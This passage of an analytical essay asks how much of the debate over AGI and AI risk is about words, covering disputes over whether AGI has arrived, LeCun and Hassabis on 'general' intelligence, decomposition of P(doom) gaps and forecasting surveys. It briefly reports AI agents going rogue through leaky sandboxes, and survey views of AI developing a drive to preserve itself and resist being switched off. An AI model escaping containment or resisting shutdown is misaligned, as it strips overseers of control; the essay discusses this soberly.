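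A more useful experiment would put a model in a situation where it could go against its user's wishes, and ask it separately what the user wanted. A model that answered correctly but still acted against those wishes would be a counterexample to the claim that models will do what their users want if they understand it. If both the answer and the action were wrong, the model might only have misunderstood. An outsider could run this experiment without deciding whether the model was intelligent or "really" had goals.

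### Has AGI already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They draw on philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, and start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

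Much of the argument concerns what general intelligence does not require. Johnson, in a University of California article about the work, lists four things that Chen and his co-authors say it doesn't require: perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, and superintelligence. They say it doesn't require a body either, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Nor do they require autonomy, and they compare language models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Slow learning doesn't count against a system, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one.

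They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes passing as human in conversation, and in a 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. In February the article put the best models in the lower two tiers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That is evidence for the superhuman tier, at least in mathematics.

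Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer no in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that the *Nature* article redefines AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. They ask for robustness across environments, reliable generalisation to new problems and autonomous goal-directed behaviour. They don't consider high scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) enough, because developers can train models on the tests or very similar material.

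The sentence S is now "AGI has arrived". Barring only "AGI" would achieve little, since "general intelligence" and "human-level intelligence" could bring back the same confusion. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, points out that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence". All these terms must therefore be barred. Let AGI₁ be broad and deep competence of the kind an individual human has, and AGI₂ be robust competence combined with autonomous pursuit of goals. A system could have AGI₁ and lack AGI₂, so both sides could be right.

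Both sides accept that language models do well on many tests, make strange mistakes, and don't form independent goals as people do. Only one side thinks the lack of independent goals matters for whether to call the models AGI. Whether AGI requires autonomy is therefore a question about the word, so long as nobody disputes how autonomous the models are.

Some of the disagreement is factual. If Quattrociocchi and his co-authors are right that models fail whenever a problem differs slightly from their training, then the models don't have the depth that AGI₁ requires either. The critics made several claims about missing abilities early in 2026, and later results have overtaken some of them:

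- They said that models struggle with long tasks. Huxiu reports that by September Astra could handle tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability. At 80% reliability the figure fell to 70 minutes. Long tasks are no longer out of reach, but doing them dependably remains a problem.
- They said that models lack flexibility in new situations. Astra then scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar game-like environments, and 99% with different software connecting it to the test. Marcus accepted that it builds symbolic models of those environments, something for which he had campaigned for years, and said that the key question was how robust the ability is. The large gap between the two scores makes this a fair question.
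- They played down AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which they thought had stayed open mainly because they were obscure. Nobody can say that about the Riemann hypothesis.
- They said that models lack persistent goals. Huxiu describes a related limit, which is that Astra invents useful notation for one task and cannot carry it over to the next.

After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI or might have no generality at all. He could ask the same question without the words "AGI" and "generality", by asking whether a system this good at mathematics, where software can check every proof, is also good at tasks that are harder to check. More mathematical results won't answer that question.

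The two sides also differ over whom to compare the models with. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly than either side. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. No individual human meets that standard. Hassabis could agree with the *Nature* article about what every model can do and still deny that AGI has arrived.

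In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how well it performs compared with humans. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived several years ago. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn from far less material than current models need. The two men could agree on how much text a model has read and how well it performs, and disagree only about whether efficient learning is part of intelligence.

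OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched Astra. Bauschard (2026) observes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was not a formal declaration that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Huxiu argues that the continuing disagreement is proof that AGI has not arrived, since a system that had reached AGI would end the argument. This doesn't follow, because if people use "AGI" for different things, a system can fully meet one definition without convincing anyone who prefers another. Huxiu itself describes four incompatible definitions, based on economic value, efficient learning, a profile of cognitive abilities and the acceleration of research.

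### Critics who want more than behaviour

Other critics would not be satisfied by better performance. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table, which lists a reply to every possible input, could do any task that a person does through a keyboard. Nobody would call the table intelligent. It would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks this is irrelevant, because the example is meant to show that intelligence is not a matter of behaviour alone.

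The example shows that if one shares Maudlin's judgement about the table, but it doesn't show that language models are like the table. The *Nature* article replies to such worries that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour and conversation, without looking inside anyone's head. Maudlin answers that people also know that other humans have human brains, and that this is relevant evidence. He seems right about this. Behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a human, but it is still evidence.

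In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour without supposing that they understand anything. But a complete account of the brain's neurons might explain human behaviour just as fully, and nobody would conclude that humans understand nothing. Knowing the general mechanism is also different from knowing how a model solves a given problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says in Johnson's piece that researchers don't understand why their systems succeeded.

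Feser (2026) goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, defining intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. On this view, computers process symbols by their physical properties, not their meaning, so however well they perform, they only simulate intelligence, as a stage magician only simulates magic. Feser also objects that defining general intelligence by "cognitive tasks" is circular if a cognitive task is just one that requires intelligence.

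One can easily answer the complaint about circularity by listing the tasks. Feser's main claim doesn't depend on the word "intelligent", because one can still ask whether a computer ever grasps the meaning of the symbols it processes. Feser says no, but someone who thinks a system grasps meaning by functioning in the right way may say yes. They might be using "meaning" differently. If so, they need to apply the method again to that word, but this may not end their dispute.

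Commenters on Feser's blog asked what practical difference the answer makes. One noted that computers that could do any human job, make revolutionary discoveries or independently develop technology to wipe out humanity would have enormous consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent. Another asked Feser to name a behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never show. Naming one would give his view a consequence that people could check. But if he thinks computers could simulate intelligent behaviour perfectly, his view gives no reason to expect less of AI or to fear it less.

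### LeCun and Hassabis on the word "general"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the term "general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange that followed a podcast interview in December 2025. LeCun said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, where computers easily beat people because people can't remember and search enough positions. Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

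Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, which is a practical lesson of the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. By "general" he meant that a system with the right architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and the large models behind current AI both come close to this. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that humans had invented the game at all.

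LeCun replied on X that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" because humans are so specialised, and added that practical efficiency matters as well as theoretical power. A trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything a computer can, but would be hopelessly slow at most problems.

A simple count supports LeCun on specialisation. With 60 yes-or-no inputs there are 2^60 possible patterns, or about 10^18, so there are roughly 2^(10^18) ways to assign a yes or a no to every pattern. If a full description of a brain takes 10^16 bits, brains of that size could carry out at most 2^(10^16) of these assignments, a vanishingly small share. But Hassabis can accept all this, because nearly all of those assignments are patternless and nobody would want to learn them. Legg and Hutter's measure deals with the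 same difficulty by giving more weight to simple environments, so one agent can score higher than another despite the theorem.

Hassabis's sense of "general" has a different weakness, in that it also covers an ordinary desktop computer with unlimited memory. Such a computer can run any program, including any learning program, so it could learn anything computable if someone installed the right software. Being able to learn anything in principle therefore does little to distinguish brains from other machines. People usually want to know how quickly a system can learn the things they care about, and how much data it needs.

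LeCun was mostly right that the dispute was about vocabulary. Without the word "general", the two men can agree that human brains are finite, learn an impressive variety of things and perform badly on most conceivable problems. They do disagree about how AI will develop. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. LeCun said there that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, because they can't build a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against a broad version of that claim, but LeCun was mainly talking about the physical world and pointed to the lack of domestic robots. His forecast about language models didn't rely on the word "general", so agreeing on what the word means would not have changed it.

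### Whether the risk depends on the label

The table sets out what each pair agrees on and what they would still have to argue about.

| Parties | What they can agree on | What is left without the word | Does a claim about risk depend on the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mitchell | A machine that used up the universe's energy on a simple task would be a catastrophe | Whether skill at achieving goals brings an understanding of what people want, and whether understanding brings action | No, unless someone infers that a machine is safe from calling it "intelligent" |
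| Chen and colleagues and Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Models do well on many tests and do not set their own goals as people do | How reliably models cope with new problems and long tasks | No, but the label may affect how far people trust the models |
| Chen and colleagues and Feser | What models can currently do | Whether a computer can grasp meaning | Not for the damage a model could do |
| LeCun and Hassabis | Human brains are finite and partly specialised | Whether language models can lead to human-level AI, and how soon | No |

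The label "intelligence" contributes little to LeCun's view of risk. He told the podcast that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. Russell's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, but LeCun draws a reassuring conclusion from this and Russell a worrying one, because the separation doesn't settle which goals a machine will have. LeCun's remark also doesn't answer Russell's example, in which a machine with no wish to dominate anyone does damage while carrying out an ordinary task.

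By October 2026 LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Several AI agents had recently gone rogue, and *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents for safety. Investigators can check whether a better sandbox would have stopped those agents, and ask whether developers will be able to contain more capable ones. They can do both without deciding whether the agents were intelligent.

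The *Nature* article also treats the label and the danger separately. It denies that autonomy makes a system more intelligent, but Johnson reports that it considers the growing autonomy of AI systems an urgent reason for responsible design and shared governance. A critic who thinks that AGI requires autonomy could support the same safeguards.

The label can still affect risk through the people who hear it. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors worry that institutions which overestimate AI will give it too much trust and authority. A hospital told that AGI has arrived might let a model make decisions unsupervised, even though the model hasn't changed. The hospital would do better to ask how often the model makes mistakes on cases like its own.

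A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, gives a different reason to care about the answer. People may want to know whether language models are "humanly intelligent" because they have to decide whether the models' interests matter morally. The commenter argues that society will find it inconvenient to say yes, and concludes, perhaps not quite seriously, that the models are not humanly intelligent. The argument fails because inconvenience is no evidence about what a model is like. A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure wouldn't settle the moral question either, because the measure counts only the rewards an agent collects, not whether it can suffer.

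## Measuring how much of a disagreement comes from definitions

Differences in definition may account for almost all of a partly verbal dispute or very little of it. When the parties can put numbers on their claims, we can estimate how much. People who argue about AI risk often quote a P(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a P(doom) of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of practically zero from LeCun. Part of that gap could come from differences in what they count as doom.

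### Splitting a gap between two probabilities

Suppose A and B give different probabilities of an existential catastrophe and also define it differently. D_A is the event as A defines it, and D_B is the event as B defines it. P_A(D_B) is the probability that A gives to the event B has in mind, and so on. The gap between their reported figures is then the sum of two parts:

P_A(D_A) − P_B(D_B) = [P_A(D_A) − P_A(D_B)] + [P_A(D_B) − P_B(D_B)]

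Both probabilities in the left-hand bracket are A's, so only the definition changes and this part of the disagreement is due to definitions. In the right-hand bracket, A and B give probabilities for the same event, so this part is due to beliefs. The equation always holds, because it only subtracts P_A(D_B) and adds it back. It is a numerical version of the method of elimination, since A and B no longer need the phrase "existential catastrophe" once they have spelled out both events.

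Take an invented example, in which the broad definition includes extinction along with some lesser catastrophes:

| | Broad existential catastrophe | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 30% | 12% |
| B's probability | 10% | 2% |

A uses the broad definition and reports 30%. B uses the narrow one and reports 2%, so they seem to be 28 percentage points apart. If A adopts B's definition, A's figure falls from 30% to 12%. Definitions then account for 18 points and beliefs for the other 10.

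If B adopted A's definition instead, B's figure would rise from 2% to 10%. Definitions would then account for only 8 points of the 28-point gap, and beliefs for the other 20. The verbal share of the dispute is 29% on this calculation, compared with 64% when A adopts B's definition.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because A gives the lesser catastrophes a probability of 18% and B gives them 8%. Changing the definition adds or removes exactly these catastrophes, so it moves A's figure by 18 points and B's by 8. Reporting three parts is clearer. Definitions alone account for 8 points, different beliefs about extinction for 10, and different beliefs about the lesser catastrophes for the remaining 10. If A and B agreed about the lesser catastrophes, the order would make no difference.

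Definitions can also hide a disagreement. If A had reported the figure for extinction and B the figure for the broad definition, they would have said 12% and 10% and probably thought they nearly agreed. But they are 20 points apart on the broad definition.

The result also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A's 30% is 15 times B's 2%. If A switches to B's definition, A's estimate falls by a factor of 2.5, and the remaining factor of 6 comes from beliefs. Definitions are then the smaller part of the gap, although they were the larger part in percentage points. Ratios are often more informative for small probabilities, since 0.1% and 1% are less than a point apart but one is ten times the other. Anyone measuring how verbal a dispute is should therefore publish all four probabilities, not just a percentage share.

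### What people count as an existential catastrophe

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation, but the exact scenarios vary. A permanent loss of most of humanity's potential is hard to turn into a question that forecasters can answer, so researchers who collect probabilities have used narrower wordings:

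- In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. It separately asked about a "catastrophe", meaning the death of 10% of humanity within five years.
- In a follow-up project, the institute counted extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.
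- AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording that AI Impacts' *FAQ* quotes.

Suppose AI takes power permanently but keeps a large human population in comfort. This could count as severe disempowerment, but not as extinction or collapse. This distinction affected at least one real forecast. In the institute's follow-up project, a participant lowered their probability of existential catastrophe partly because they had moved some of that probability to an AI "takeover". They had not become more confident that people would stay in control.

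*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from the 2022 tournament that can be used in the decomposition. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe due to AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. If the expert quotes the figure for catastrophe and the superforecaster the one for extinction, they are 11.62 percentage points apart. If the expert then switches to extinction, the gap shrinks by 9 points, so definitions account for 77% of it. If the superforecaster switches to catastrophe instead, definitions account for 1.75 points, or 15%.

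The result varies less when measured in ratios. The expert's figure is about 32 times the superforecaster's, and definitions account for a factor of 4 or 5.6, depending on who switches definitions. Either way, a sizeable disagreement about AI remains. This conversation is invented, but people who quote P(doom) figures without defining them could easily have one like it.

### Forecasters who shared a definition

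If everyone uses the same definition, the part of the gap due to definitions should disappear. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project came close to testing this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and in calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change each other's minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

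All participants forecast the same event, existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, as the institute defined it. At the start, the median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and the median sceptic 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Several participants attributed their changes to news about AI policy rather than to the debate.

The disagreement changed when the researchers asked about other outcomes and longer periods. The "bad outcomes" in the table are extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10, each caused by AI.

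| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| At least one bad outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| At least one bad outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Widening the outcome brought the two groups much closer as a ratio but not in percentage points. Lengthening the period to a thousand years brought them closer on both scales. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics gave 12% to a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 and 20% to one between 2200 and 3023. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate questions need not add up. A proper decomposition would use each person's own forecasts.)

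Some arguments over whether AI will "end in disaster" may therefore come from people having different outcomes or time periods in mind. But that can't explain the 20-point gap over existential catastrophe by 2100, because both groups were given the same definition and deadline. They could also summarise each other's arguments well, so they probably weren't just misunderstanding each other.

Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Sceptics argued that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful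 systems. They also saw no compelling reason to expect AI to develop goals that led it to kill everyone. These are disagreements about how the world works, and they won't be easy to settle soon. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would detect dangerous capabilities by 2030, and learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

The project can't show how much of the public argument about AI is verbal, because the researchers picked participants for their disagreement and a shared definition stopped them from disagreeing about what counts as a catastrophe. Participants could still use vaguer words differently. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. If either sceptic argued with a concerned participant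 over whether the risk was "high", the two might find that they differed about the number but agreed about what to do.

### Two descriptions of one milestone

AI Impacts has done roughly the reverse by giving random groups of researchers differently worded questions. The groups should have similar beliefs on average, so any large gap between their answers must come from the questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues.

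Some forecasters predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others predicted when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. In 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

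A journalist who read that researchers expect "human-level AI" in 2047 could argue with one who read 2116, even though both figures come from the same survey. The two descriptions seem to refer to nearly the same event, so this isn't an ordinary verbal dispute. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. If respondents had been consistent, the change of wording would have moved the date very little.

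Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. Also, only the question about machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about labour came after questions about specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may make automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" in general.

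The format of a question can change the answers even when the definition stays the same. Some respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and others gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and only 17 in the second. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, mentions a far larger effect in an earlier survey by the institute. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. The decomposition would attribute that whole difference to belief, because the event was the same. It therefore helps to check that both people answered in the same format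 before dividing a gap between definition and belief.

Wording doesn't always have such a large effect. The 2023 survey had three versions of a question about extinction or similar disempowerment, one of them limited to the next hundred years. AI Impacts reports that the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The figures look fairly robust, but many people may also choose a small, round number for any question of this kind.

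The 2023 dates are old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

### Forecasting what a panel will call AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

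Panellists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than forecasting its existence directly. The median expert gave an 80% probability of the panel agreeing before 2100 and, if it agreed at all, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The detailed definition removes many of the differences over "AGI" that the parties had in the last section. But a panellist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2035 might still answer 2040 if they think their colleagues will be slow to accept that it does. The answers therefore combine forecasts about AI and about how other people will apply the definition. A footnote to the results also describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could beat 90% of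 accountants without beating the best one, so a reader who relied on the footnote would misunderstand what the panel had forecast.

Another question in the same survey avoids the problem. Panellists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Any disagreement about what AGI is can't explain why these dates differ.

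An earlier question for the same panel produced a figure that looked like a probability but wasn't one. In 2025, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. The institute at first presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Bouchard objected that a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure of it. The institute changed its wording in December 2025.

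Bouchard also thought the "slow" scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that other people believed AI had already reached it. They had all read the same detailed description, so they probably disagreed about what AI could already do or how strictly to read the description.

### Why experts say they disagree

Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI, most of whom had published at a major machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Field gave everyone the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and safety researchers were much more inclined to think so than academics. Unless respondents ignored the definition, they disagreed about the methods.

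Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents thought of AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved system. Others thought of it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Field concludes that some disagreements come from deeper differences in how experts think of AI. Whether people can switch a system off doesn't depend on what they call it, so that disagreement isn't merely about the word "AI".

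Field did not define "catastrophic risks", so respondents may well have meant different things by the term. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, and 43% agreed that the risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. This is consistent, since a risk can be overstated and still worth worrying about. But in the written comments, some respondents wrote about AI destroying humanity, while one wrote about slow harms to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Respondents only rated their agreement with statements, so there are no probabilities to decompose.

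The survey also suggests that some disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Someone who has never met an argument is neither using its words in a different sense nor rejecting it after consideration. Explaining the argument might change their mind, or they might understand it and reject it, as many of the sceptics in the forecasting project did.

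### Looking for verbal disputes in what people say

Forecasting projects and surveys supply their own definitions or leave respondents to guess, so finding out how often definitions divide people in ordinary argument requires studying what they say outside questionnaires. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which run up to March 2026 in the paper's latest version. They used several language models to break guests' remarks about AI into five types of premises: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and had the models identify the premises that clashed.

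The analysis focused on "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements. In the average pair, 40.1% of these were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values, which leaves about 4% for definitions.

The true share is probably higher. Before looking for clashes, Koçak and colleagues dropped the 18% of pairs whose conclusions one person could consistently hold. That makes sense for studying real disagreements, but it would also remove many merely verbal ones. The models may also have misclassified some verbal clashes. For example, they paired LeCun's conclusion that catastrophic risks are manageable with Yampolskiy's that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. These are compatible if "manageable" allows for a small remaining risk, but the models traced the dispute to questions such as whether AI will improve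 gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun and Yampolskiy surely do disagree about that, given their P(doom) figures, but they may also mean different things by "under control". Two human reviewers checked the models' extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the clashes.

Definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions. Only 26% of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions conflicted, and definitional clashes were somewhat more common than expected from the mix of premises, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Several arguments depended on whether a relationship with an AI could count as genuine. So a low figure for existential risk doesn't show that other disputes about AI are equally free of verbal confusion.

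Allen and Groth (2025) tried to detect disagreements over meaning directly in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, though not in debates about AI risk. They gave nine language models 250 statements from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, along with the matching Wikipedia summaries, and asked each model whether each statement was true and why. Another language model then read the explanations and judged whether any rejection was about the meaning of a word.

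On average, the models rejected 24.6% of the statements, and the judge attributed about 40% of these rejections to differences over meaning. The weakest model rejected half of the statements and also had the most disagreements over meaning, which suggests that some of those disagreements were ordinary mistakes. In one case, a model denied that chocolate is made from sugar because sugar isn't a primary ingredient. It may have read "made from" narrowly, or it may have been confused, since it also claimed that the summary did not mention sugar as a material and then noted that, according to the summary, people add sugar to make sweet chocolate.

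Allen and Groth acknowledge that no human had checked the judge's verdicts and that it might mistake other errors for disagreements over meaning. They plan to have people read the statements and say whether each disagreement is about the facts or the meaning of a term. Doing the same with pairs of claims about AI risk, including those that Koçak and colleagues dropped, would show whether 4% is roughly right.

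## When the disagreement cannot be stated without the word

When people have nothing left to say without the contested word, their disagreement is usually verbal, as in the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet. But the disagreement can also be real, if their language has no other words for the point at issue.

Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. He imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". Suppose two of its speakers disagree about whether their late king was good. Without the word, they can still list the wars he fought and the taxes he raised, and they may agree on the whole list. That wouldn't show that they agree about the king, because their language has no other words for stating a moral disagreement.

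### Bedrock concepts

People can run out of moral words too. Chalmers describes a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about when an act is right. The consequentialist says an act is right if it has the best consequences. The Kantian says it is right if it has some other property, such as treating nobody merely as a means. The subscript gambit gives each definition its own word, right₁ and right₂, and the two philosophers can agree about which acts are right₁ and which are right₂. They may still disagree about whether people always ought to do what is right₁. But "ought" is so close in meaning to "right" that this is little progress, and if they split "ought" the same way, they will agree about ought₁ and ought₂ as well. Once they have given up every moral word, they may be unable to state any disagreement, even though one thinks a particular act was right and the other thinks it was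 wrong.

Chalmers thinks their dispute is a real one that has reached bedrock. It involves a concept so basic that nobody can restate the dispute in more basic terms. Consciousness may be another such concept. People who disagree about whether mice are conscious can ask instead whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these are the same question in different words. Two people could get stuck in the same way over an AI model if they agreed about how it works and everything it does but not about whether it has experiences.

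Evidence can still matter to a bedrock dispute. Someone may believe that mice are conscious because of how mice behave, and give up that belief after learning that they behave differently. The behaviour is a reason for the belief, but the two sides disagree about whether mice are conscious.

Chalmers rarely allows that a dispute is "bedrock", because anyone who couldn't explain what they were arguing about could claim that it was. If two people agree on everything about an object that they can express without the word "car", any remaining dispute over whether it is a car is verbal. His candidates for bedrock include the moral "ought", a similar "ought" for beliefs, phenomenal consciousness, existence, negation, natural necessity, relative location, temporal order, "I", "now" and possibly explanation. "AGI", "intelligence" and "safe" are not on the list. Other philosophers would add intentional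 states, which are mental states about something, such as beliefs. That might cover Feser's question of whether a computer can grasp what its symbols mean.

A bedrock concept doesn't have to refer to anything fundamental in nature. Charge may be one of the basic properties of matter, but people who disagree about a particle's charge can restate their disagreement as one about how the particle behaves, so the concept of charge isn't bedrock.

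Chalmers suggests several signs that a concept is bedrock. One is that philosophers keep using the concept to analyse others but fail to analyse it. Another is that nobody can find a disagreement underlying the disputes that use it. A third comes from open-question arguments. Someone who knows that an act has the best consequences can still sensibly ask whether people ought to do it, which suggests that "ought" doesn't just mean "has the best consequences". None of these signs is foolproof, because somebody may later find the missing analysis.

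In his slides *Primitive Concepts*, Chalmers offers a more usable test. A concept is primitive if people can't tell whether the word for it applies from a description that avoids the word and its close relatives. "Knowledge" isn't primitive in this sense. Although philosophers have struggled to define it, readers can usually judge whether someone knows something from a story about what that person believes, why they believe it and whether it is true. "Touching" isn't primitive either, because a description of where two bodies are is enough to tell whether they touch. Chalmers thinks no description that leaves out experience would be enough to tell whether something is conscious.

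The slides test has trouble with "ought". A reader given a description of a killing with no moral words in it can still judge that nobody ought to have done it, so by this test "ought" looks no more primitive than "knowledge". But Chalmers points out that moral truths might follow from nonmoral ones by reasoning alone, even though people who agree on all the nonmoral truths can have real moral disagreements. It therefore helps to give the description to two readers. If they could reach opposite verdicts without either misunderstanding the word, the concept may be bedrock, though deciding whether someone has misunderstood the word still takes judgement.

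Philosophers also disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Chalmers cites Daniel Dennett's view that once people have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Dennett would therefore see at most a verbal dispute between the two people who agree on everything an AI model does but disagree about whether it is conscious, while Chalmers would say the dispute may be real. Some moral subjectivists think that people who agree on the nonmoral facts can have only verbal disputes about morality, because they are talking about different preferences. Calling such a dispute verbal therefore means taking a side in a philosophical disagreement.

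### Whether to run a risk

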